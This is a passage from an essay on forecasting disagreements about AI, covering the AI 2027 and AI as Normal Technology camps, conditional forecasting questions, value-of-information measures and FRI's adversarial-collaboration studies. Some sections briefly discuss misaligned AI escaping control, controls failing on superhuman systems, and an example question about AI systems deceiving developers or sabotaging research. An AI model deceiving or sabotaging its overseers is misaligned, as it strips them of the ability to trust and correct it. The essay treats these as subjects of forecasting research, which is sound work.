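The two sides disagree about what counts as a moderate position. Narayanan and Kapoor place their expectations for AI's effects on work toward the aggressive end of the range among economists, and they suggest that a reader looking for a moderate view may find it in their essay.

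The economic argument in AI as Normal Technology is that more capable AI won't remove the barriers to its spread. Its safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The two arguments have little in common, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. For example, someone could expect AI to change the economy slowly and still worry that a misaligned system will escape control. This mixed view is more useful than a midpoint between the two accounts because it separates two questions that people tend to answer together.

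### The joint essay

The magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* on November 12, 2025. Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft from conversations with the others at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere. Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland then revised it with him until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The essay lists eleven points of agreement. The first five are mainly about what will happen, and the rest mainly about what people should do.

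| What both sides agree on | What they still dispute or qualify |
|---|---|
| 1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology | The *AI 2027* authors think it may stop being normal slightly earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would not be normal | Whether this will happen |
| 3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much this reveals about real work |
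| 4. AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | How long the failures will last |
| 5. AI will be at least as important as the internet | How much more important |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| 7. Today's AI should not control critical systems | The *AI 2027* authors might accept this later, after rigorous proof of safety |
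| 8. Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits | None stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to track AI | None stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether automated research would cause an explosion |

Together, the first two agreements have the form of a double crux. Both sides think AI will remain a normal technology as long as strong AGI doesn't arrive, and that it won't if strong AGI arrives within a decade. But this follows almost entirely from the definition of strong AGI, since an AI that can do virtually everything people do, as well as they do but faster and more cheaply, could hardly leave the world normal. In such a case, CFAR advises looking for a more specific question that would help settle whether strong AGI is coming.

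Some of the wording also makes the agreement seem closer than it is. Both sides believe it is "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI will outscore experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Someone who gives this a 15% chance and someone who gives it 80% could both accept that sentence. Both sides also say they wouldn't be that surprised if AI systems at the end of 2029 couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Joint editing tends to produce sentences like these because everyone can keep objecting until the wording is weak enough. But it also makes it hard to misrepresent anyone, which was a problem in the earlier replies. Carlini could have kept this advantage and avoided much of the vagueness by having each author privately write a probability next to each prediction.

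### Three remaining disagreements

The largest disagreement is about where strong AGI would come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on an AI system's environment as well as on the system itself, so they don't expect anyone to create it in a laboratory by making language models bigger. They think developers would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would slow them down. *AI 2027* predicts rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade. When the essay came out, their medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

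A reader asked each side a question in the comments. The question for Narayanan and Kapoor was whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI could learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. The question for *AI 2027* was whether its forecast would hold if AI automated 60% to 70% of research tasks by 2027 but people still had to supply the creative ideas. By Amdahl's law, doing 70% of the work instantly would make research only 3.3 times as fast. Either question could serve as the missing C, because people can check the answer before strong AGI exists.

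The two sides also disagree about how much benchmarks show about real work. SWE-Bench tests whether AI can fix real software problems. Narayanan and Kapoor think a superhuman score on it would not mean that AI can start replacing software engineers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* agrees that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but considers it smaller, and treats RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. More benchmark scores won't settle this disagreement. It would help to take a benchmark on which AI already beats experts and check, two or three years later, how much of the corresponding job people still do.

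The last disagreement is about safeguards. Both sides want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and both think controls other than alignment can help with weaker systems. But *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. This may not be an independent disagreement, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anything so superhuman is coming. To test this, someone could ask them how likely the controls would be to hold if strong AGI existed in 2032. If their estimate was low, the disagreement about safeguards would come from the disagreement about whether strong AGI is coming.

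### Letting a language model find the premises

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, looks for points of disagreement without asking the opponents. The researchers used several language models to analyze what "doomers" and "boomers" said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They sorted the speakers' premises into four kinds: definitional, factual, causal and moral. In the 2025 exchanges, a premise about what "strong AGI" means would be definitional, one about the share of doctors who use chatbots would be factual, and the claim that automated research leads to superintelligence would be causal. A moral premise might be that preventing extinction matters more than curing diseases sooner.

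The study traced disputes about existential risk to different causal premises about whether complex systems behave as designed or develop behavior of their own. It traced disputes about jobs to different premises about whether theories based on past technologies apply to AI. Neither kind of dispute involved significant disagreement about moral values. The joint essay fits this finding, since its writers agreed on a good deal of policy but held different theories of what drives progress. This also suggests that pairs looking for a crux should usually start by asking what each person believes about cause and effect.

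However, not every stated premise is a crux. Alexander's team put forward several facts about doctors and lawyers that it could have given up without changing its conclusion. A model also can't extract a premise that nobody states. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned recursive self-improvement in their original essay, so a model reading it might have found too little to compare with the other side's most important claim. The podcast's guests may also share more values with each other than members of the public do. Language models are probably best used to draft a list of candidate premises. The people concerned can then state how much their forecast would change if each premise were false.

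### Testing the shared predictions

If two theories predict the same events, observing those events can't show which theory is right. An experiment with forecasters who disagreed about AI risk also found few near-term cruxes, so the failure in July was probably not specific to the participants. But two people can agree that something probably won't happen and still assign it very different probabilities.

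Suppose the fast view gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and the slow view gives it 2%. Both sides would then say that it probably won't arrive by that date. A reader who starts out evenly divided between the views should become 95% confident in the fast view if it does arrive, and should still give the fast view 38% if it doesn't. The outcome both sides expect would therefore do little to settle the argument. The joint essay hints at such a gap in probabilities when it says that *AI 2027* agrees "only barely" with the prediction that strong AGI won't arrive by then.

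The two sides can also be wrong about something they agree on. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams reports that AI had already produced a computer-checked proof of another Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million reward.

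The authors could reply that mathematics isn't an experimental science, or that a human collaborated on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The essay doesn't define "independently" or "new science," so the prediction is hard to score. Still, few people who read it in 2025 would have expected these results within about a year. Opponents who agree on something may have the same blind spot, as Team A and Team B did in 1976. The prediction also combined two kinds of problem. A computer can check a mathematical proof quickly, whereas a new drug has to go through years of trials. Separate predictions for fields with fast and slow checking might have revealed a question on which the two theories disagree.

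### What became of the metrics

At the end of the joint essay, the authors said they were working together on metrics to help distinguish the two futures before either arrived, and told readers to stay tuned. A year later, they do not appear to have published any together.

Narayanan and Kapoor have developed their own tests with other researchers in a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, a paper by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, argues that benchmarks can make AI look either better or worse than it is. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to specify and grade automatically, which can inflate scores. But a post of the same title on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter points out that a capable agent can also fail because of a trivial obstacle, such as a website that asks visitors to prove they're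 human. CRUX therefore gives agents a few long, messy tasks and has people examine in detail what they did. The post presents an experiment by Carlini as one model for this approach. He had Claude agents build a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run, and it could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

In the first CRUX test, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. In a later test, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A repeat of the research test with another AI system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, led to the same kinds of failure.

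Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped organize the CSET workshop, co-wrote the CRUX paper, but nobody from the *AI 2027* team did. CRUX may well be a good measure of progress, but the *AI 2027* team hasn't said in advance which results would change their minds. They use other measures, mainly METR's. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their usual method, which extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, had huge weaknesses. People disagree strongly about how to extend that trend, and the choice can lead to vastly different forecasts. The group added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

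### Both views in November 2026

Both camps published new statements on November 10, 2026. In one, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They rely on a rough estimate from METR, which would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a speedup of about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Simple extrapolations put the AI researcher's arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match the current speedup.

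The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later between April and November 2025, and have since moved their forecasts earlier. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task length AI must handle to automate coding from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

The other statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a nonprofit called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Its founders still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. But the first of their four research questions is now about recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed in 2025. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended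 ones, and think agents can't yet do open-ended research. In July, Narayanan had argued that no milestone companies reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. So even if self-improvement would make him rethink the framework, he may not expect it to affect most jobs quickly.

Both statements could be true of the present. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 41% of the research work instantly and none of the rest, research would go 1.7 times as fast. Agents could produce that speedup while still failing to write an acceptable paper by themselves. In the explosion model, research would also reach 1.7 times its original speed before getting much faster.

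The statements differ about the next year or so, a difference the searchers of July 2025 could not find in their predictions. Anyone in Lifland's group who now gives a 65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 can no longer accept the joint essay's prediction that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give no probability for 2027, but they plan to repeat their research tests regularly with better models. Before the next round, both groups could write down how likely they think reviewers are to accept an agent's paper, and what they would conclude from either result.

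A policy could still make this test inconclusive. The AI 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but its authors are calling for an industry-wide pause. If a pause happens and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the two sides will probably disagree about whether the pause was the reason.

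## Turning branch points into conditional forecasting questions

To judge whether a branch point matters, an opponent needs to know how each possible result would change the forecaster's view of the larger outcome. A forecast of the event alone doesn't include this information, but the forecaster can provide it by answering conditional questions. Researchers have worked out how to write such questions and how to measure the value of an answer. The evidence that this works better than picking popular questions is encouraging but comes from very few people.

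### From a branch point to a question

The first step is to choose a branch point and name the long-run outcome it might affect. In *AI 2027*, the obvious branch point is the committee's vote on Agent-4, and the outcome is human extinction. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), defines extinction as the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

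A first draft of the question might be:

*Will an AI company keep using a system that it knows is misaligned?*

Nobody could score this. It has no date and doesn't say which companies count. People disagree about what "misaligned" means, and a company can know something without admitting it. A better version might read:

*Between January 1, 2027, and December 31, 2028, will Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI keep using an AI system for its own AI research for at least 30 days after its safety team recommends in writing that it stop, because the team believes the system has deceived its developers or sabotaged their work?*

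*The question resolves yes if, by June 30, 2029, the company, a court or a government body confirms the recommendation and the continued use, or two major news organizations report having seen documents that show both. Behavior in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A retrained version is the same system unless the safety team has withdrawn its recommendation. Otherwise the question resolves no.*

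The 30 days give a company time to shut a system down in an orderly way. The rule about tests exists because safety researchers often deliberately provoke systems into behaving badly, and the extra six months allow time for secret documents to come out. FRI's question writers similarly checked for cases where a question would resolve yes even though the event that mattered had not happened, or no even though it had. They also adjusted thresholds so that neither answer would be too unlikely.

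The last step is to ask each forecaster for three probabilities: the chance that the question resolves yes, the chance of the outcome if it does, and the chance of the outcome if it doesn't. These have to be consistent with the forecaster's overall estimate of the outcome. Suppose someone gives extinction a 1% chance overall, the event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the event happens. The chance of both would then be 0.2 × 10%, or 2%, which is twice the 1% overall estimate. FRI's forecasters often gave answers like this at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise.

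In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, prefers to keep the mismatch. In Molly's example, an expert first forecasts 10%, but their answers about a related event imply 13%. Molly considers the event informative because thinking about it changed the expert's mind. But thinking about ways Canada could break up also changed the minds of Tetlock's foxes, and made their forecasts worse. It is safer to show the expert both numbers and ask which one they believe.

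### How much an answer is worth

Suppose Maya, who worries about AI, and Tom, who doesn't, both answer the question about ignored recommendations.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction, as of today | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the question resolves yes | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of extinction if it resolves yes | 44% | 1% |
| Chance of extinction if it resolves no | 12% | 0.05% |

Maya's numbers are consistent, since 0.25 × 44% + 0.75 × 12% = 20%. To see how much she should expect to learn, FRI calculates the value of information, which weighs the size of each possible change of mind by its probability. The size of a change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If p is the current belief and q the updated one, it is

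KL(q ‖ p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is zero if the belief stays the same, and it grows as the two beliefs move apart. For Maya, a yes is worth

0.44 × log₂(0.44/0.20) + 0.56 × log₂(0.56/0.80) = 0.212 bits.

A no lowers her probability from 20% to 12% and is worth 0.033 bits. She thinks a yes has a 25% chance, so the value of information is 0.25 × 0.212 + 0.75 × 0.033, or 0.078 bits.

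That number means little by itself, so FRI divides it by the largest value any question could have for Maya, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. Since she starts at 20%, learning the answer would give her 0.722 bits on average. The question about ignored recommendations has about 11% of that value.

Tom's answer also comes to about 11% of his maximum, although in bits the question is worth about 65 times less to him than to Maya. He was already nearly certain, so he had little to learn. Dividing by the maximum lets us compare the two, but it can hide a practical difference. Maya might change her career if she went from 20% to 44%, while Tom could go from 0.1% to 1% without changing his plans.

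The measure gives a low score to a likely event that wouldn't change anyone's mind, and to a shocking event if it is unlikely enough. Suppose an event would raise Tom's estimate from 0.1% to 50%. He can give that event at most a 0.2% chance, because a higher chance would push his overall estimate above 0.1%. A question about the event would score about 82% of his maximum if he gave it a 0.2% chance, but only about 3.5% if he gave it a 0.01% chance.

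### When an answer would widen the gap

Maya and Tom both find the question informative, but that doesn't make it a shared crux. If it resolves yes, both would become more worried, but Maya would move much further, and the gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to 43. If it resolves no, the gap would shrink to about 12 points.

FRI uses a second measure, the value of discrimination, to calculate whether an answer is likely to bring two people closer together. It measures their disagreement by how much each would gain by adopting the other's belief if the other were right. It then compares their disagreement now with the disagreement they should expect after the answer. The two also disagree about how likely a yes is, so FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. Maya's odds are 1 to 3 and Tom's are 1 to 19, which gives about 1 to 7.5, or a 12% chance.

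Their disagreement by this measure would grow to 1.7 times its current size if the question resolves yes and shrink to 0.6 times if it resolves no. The average, weighted by the compromise, is 0.73, so they should expect their disagreement to shrink by about 27%. The value of discrimination is positive because both think the question will probably resolve no.

A question can be worth more to one person and still have a negative value of discrimination. Suppose Maya and Tom both give some other event a 50% chance. Maya's forecast would move to 35% if it happened and to 5% if it didn't, while Tom's would stay at 0.1% either way. This question is worth about 15% of the maximum to Maya, more than the first one. But their disagreement would either double or fall to about a fifth, and on average it would grow by 9%. The question is a crux only for Maya, and the answer would mostly show how far her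 forecast can move.

People looking for cruxes should calculate both values and publish the gap after each answer. Maya and Tom's 27% is an average of a likely narrowing of their gap and an unlikely but large widening, and they would want to know that before using the question to settle their argument.

### The conditional trees study

FRI tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than the ones already on forecasting sites. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance of extinction, then named an event that could happen by around 2030 and would raise that chance a lot. Assuming that event had happened, they named another for around 2050, and usually a third for around 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram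 in which each event changes the probability of what comes after it.

The interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance, but people still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely ones. Scenario authors probably have the same habit. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, and later thought they should have. Several experts said the exercise had made them think in new ways.

The team turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction at around 1% or less, judged each question in about a minute. The team used these quick judgments, and others from colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well, to choose a smaller set for the main survey, where the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. They also judged ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

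Among questions resolving by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some advantage was to be expected, since most of the interview questions had passed a screening for informativeness and the others had been chosen for popularity. McCaslin and colleagues make the same point, noting that forecasting sites aren't trying to maximize the value of information.

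The best near-term question asked whether AI systems would, by 2030, shut many people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, mostly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question was therefore worth 25% of the maximum to that person, while its average value to the other seven must have been only about 0.5%. A question about whether experts would consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap scored 1.37%, and the superforecasters agreed more about its value.

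Eleven experts, most of them much more worried, each judged a few of the questions. Questions resolving by 2030 gave them an average of 0.63% of the maximum, compared with 5.9% for later ones. This suggests that the argument will be hard to settle soon, although only four to six experts answered each question.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions, which resembles judging 16 short scenarios whose probabilities must add up to 100%. On average, they would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. Their average estimate for extinction was 0.94% in this survey, up from 0.25% in the main one, because two of them had raised theirs about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues say that events in the intervening months or the exercise itself could explain the change. If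 the exercise was responsible, imagining the combinations affected these two forecasters in the same way that Tetlock's branching questions affected the foxes.

The method takes a lot of work. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to judge the resulting questions. FRI now recommends writing only one or two questions per interview, perhaps with help from language models. No larger repeat of the study seems to have appeared, but FRI has since run an experiment that measured crux values between opposed groups, and some of its researchers have worked on testing AI-written questions. The earliest questions in the main survey resolve in 2030, when researchers could ask the participants for new estimates and check whether their views changed as much as they had predicted.

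### Questions built on published scenarios

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the study's best questions to the public. The series contains the extinction question, questions about four of the nearer-term events, and four conditional pairs. For each pair, forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if one of the events happens and if it doesn't. The series runs until July 2100.

Metaculus has also built question series on scenarios. One covers the main milestones in each of the Foresight Institute's two AI Pathways futures. Metaculus also lists 16 questions based on *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project advised on these questions, which cover AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight.

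Milestone questions help readers check whether a story is on schedule, but they don't show what anyone should conclude if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor could see every capability milestone in *AI 2027* met on time and still expect slow effects on society. If the series included question pairs like those for the conditional trees, readers could see which milestones matter to whom. Even two or three pairs would help, and few people will spend 20 minutes on each of 16.

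### Questions written by machines

Language models can now do much of the work that made FRI's study expensive. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions in the fall of 2025. AI agents with web access then checked whether each question was clear, hard enough to be interesting, and possible to resolve, and the system kept 1,499 of them.

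An expert checked 100 of these machine-generated questions and found three impossible to resolve. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the whole set are unresolvable, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus. The margin of error extends up to 8.4%, so the machine-generated questions are at least about as good as the human ones, but may not be better.

*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) applies the same tools to research papers. The system extracts claims from a paper, writes questions about them, and has one AI agent object to each question while another looks for cases that would make it ambiguous. Only 16 of more than 300 draft questions survived. A run on six sources typically costs $15 to $30. The system accepts any text, so an author could give it a scenario.

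But a well-written question isn't necessarily a crux. Bosse and colleagues' filters don't measure how much an answer would change anyone's view of a larger outcome, and Hillebrandt's system ranks questions by qualities such as importance and urgency. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested whether language models can identify cruxes. They gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with recent news, and asked them to name an informative event in the next month for each question. They then measured how far the question's market price moved around the time the event's outcome became known.

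The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits per question. Picking a random moment would have scored 0.007, and picking the largest price movement in hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random. Claude's questions had some practical value. When Dai and colleagues gave forecasters the answers to them, the forecasters' average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. More capable models wrote better questions (a correlation of 0.90), and models much stronger than Claude Opus 4.6 are now available.

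Models also seem to be bad at predicting what their own forecasts will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had language models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 other events several times each. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which they differed, then checked whether models asked beforehand had named the same questions. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if shuffled at random. For one game, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but the forecasts differed about how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

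The result supports writing the scenarios first and looking for cruxes afterwards, though most of these models were small and nobody has run the same test on people. An author could have a model write ten continuations of the same story, compare them in pairs, and list the facts on which they differ. These would be cruxes for the model, so the author would still have to ask the human opponents whether the same facts matter to them.

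### Wording that loses the point

A scorable question is usually a proxy for what people care about, and the two can differ a lot. The expert who suggested FRI's best near-term question described AI locking many people out of control of their lives, followed by an insufficient response. The final version left out the insufficient response, so it resolves yes if, for example, AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's population from their money for a year, even if the government then fixes the problem. FRI notes that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in about a year over suspected financial crime. That is more than one account for every hundred residents, so banks' automated fraud checks could come close to making the question resolve yes if the freezes lasted.

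Measures that are easy to look up may have little to do with the subject. In notes on a past forecasting tournament, Open Philanthropy questions using the TOP500 list of supercomputers to track AI progress, because most of those machines run scientific simulations. One of FRI's 75 questions relied on the same list.

The question about ignored recommendations has this problem too. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that a company will ignore such a recommendation, but that only half of these cases will become public, so she puts 25% on a yes. If the question resolves no, there is still a one-in-three chance, by her estimates, that a company secretly ignored one. The answer would be more informative if companies had to report such recommendations to a regulator.

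Small differences in wording can also change what a question measures. In October 2025, traders in the market were estimating whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model in Dai and colleagues' test wrote a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another wrote one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The arrests came on October 25 and moved the price by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits. The gap partly reflects how the test keeps score, since someone who had heard nothing until the charges would have learned about the arrests at the same time. But people who follow AI closely are like the traders, and may have already changed their minds by the time an official report confirms that something happened.

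### Signs, causes and branches that never happen

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study would become more worried about extinction after a "warning shot," a serious but limited incident caused by AI. A reader commenting on the study's announcement found this surprising, since a warning shot might alarm governments into acting and so make people safer.

Both can be true. In this invented example, a warning makes catastrophe less likely whether AI is hard or easy to control.

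| | AI is hard to control (30% chance) | AI is easy to control (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning shot | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a warning shot | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe without one | 40% | 2% |

Someone with these beliefs should still raise their estimate of catastrophe to 22% if they see a warning shot and lower it to 8% if they don't. The warning helps, but it is also strong evidence that AI is hard to control. McCaslin and colleagues allowed for this and didn't ask whether the links in their trees were causal. That is fine for finding cruxes, but it could be a serious mistake when choosing policies, because a reader could wrongly conclude from the numbers that preventing warning shots would cut the risk by more than half. Anyone planning to act on an answer should also ask what would happen if someone caused or prevented the event and everything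 else stayed the same.

The committee's vote in *AI 2027* needs to be turned into a conditional question. The question of whether a company will ignore a safety team's recommendation to stop covers both the warning and the company's response. The answer could be no because the warning never came, or because it came and the company stopped. To isolate the company's decision, an author would have to ask separately whether a safety team will recommend stopping and whether the company will continue if the team does.

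The second question becomes void if no team makes such a recommendation. Any forecast about what follows an event has this problem, because nobody can score it unless the event happens. If a scenario depends on four branch points in a row, and each has a 50% chance of going the way the scenario describes, there is about a 6% chance that a forecast about the ending can be scored. Forecasters have little reason to work hard on questions that will probably be void, because nobody can tell careful answers from careless ones without a score.

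Dai and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They could see how the market reacted to what happened but not how it would have reacted to the opposite, so they can't say how valuable any single question was and report only averages over many questions. Scenario authors can similarly ask about several events that each have a 20% to 80% chance, so that about half of the conditional forecasts apply to something that happened. They can also choose a nearer outcome, such as whether a developer loses control of a system by 2030. If the outcome is extinction by 2100, people can check whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would, but not whether those changes were correct.

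### Questions that opponents read differently

One of FRI's questions asked whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. If it did, the experts would on average consider extinction 1.5 times as likely, and the superforecasters 0.8 times as likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The experts may have been picturing a misaligned one. The value of information measures how far forecasts move but not in which direction, so authors should always publish the conditional probabilities too.

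Opponents may also think in different categories. Molly imagines Arjun, who thinks about how competent institutions are in general, and Bernice, who judges separately how well a government would handle each crisis. If a government fails in one crisis, Arjun expects it to fail in the next, so he learns almost nothing from a second question about competence. Both questions are critical to Bernice. A tree built from either person's questions would make the other look confused or stubborn.

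The two 2025 camps have a similar problem. A question that begins "If a company builds superintelligence by 2030" fits *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They could refuse to answer, or give a probability for an event they define differently. A question about whether a company has laid off most of its human researchers avoids the word, though it may also lose some of what *AI 2027* means by it.

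Molly suggests that each person write a tree and then forecast on the other's. They can then check whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or how closely it is linked to other events. Before giving any numbers, each should describe in a sentence or two the world they picture if the answer is yes. For the 2070 question, these descriptions would probably have shown that the experts and the superforecasters were thinking about different futures.

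## Searching for cruxes with the other side: an experiment on AI risk

One side working alone may never think of the event that would change an opponent's mind. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents look for it together. They agree in advance on how to test or map their disagreement, often with help from someone neutral. This makes it harder for either side to pick a favorable test or explain away the result. The online essay *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with introducing the term, and recommends the method for disputes about AI because they are so polarized.

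### Opponents who design a test together

Kahneman tried the method himself with another psychologist, Ralph Hertwig, in a project published in 2001. They disagreed about whether the conjunction fallacy disappears when people estimate numbers of cases instead of probabilities. They worked on experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but still interpreted the results differently.

Agreeing on a test can be the hardest part. For a study in *Political Psychology*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or no group in particular hold their beliefs most rigidly. The opponents listed 44 existing measures of rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change their minds when they see evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by a tiny amount,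 about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The researchers concluded that broad claims about a strong link between ideology and this kind of rigidity are probably unwarranted.

Language models can do some of the preparation. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues worked with two camps that disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Models organized the camps' claims and suggested experiments. The researchers refined the designs and ran two experiments, after which the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. They did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so nobody knows how much the models helped.

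These opponents could collect new data to get an answer, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that may or may not happen by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked opponents on AI risk to search for the best proxy they could find, a question that would have an answer by 2030.

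### The tournament that came first

FRI had already run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

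Critics such as Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. FRI therefore tried again with fewer people, a single subject and much more time.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second attempt, which took place in April and May 2023. A version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all taken part in the tournament, where they put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which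 funded the project.

The skeptics began by reading essays that argue for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

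The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The debate contributed little even to this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. One skeptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher.

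Another skeptic had put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 million, but also saw an even chance of revising that figure within seven years, almost certainly upward. The skeptic recognized this as a problem, since someone who expects to raise a forecast should raise it now, and multiplied the figure by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, admitting that there was very little logic behind the second change.

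### Could they state each other's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the groups had not engaged with each other or did not understand each other's arguments.

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants attributed the same arguments to them. The skeptics knew that their opponents worried about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and developers' incentives to hurry.

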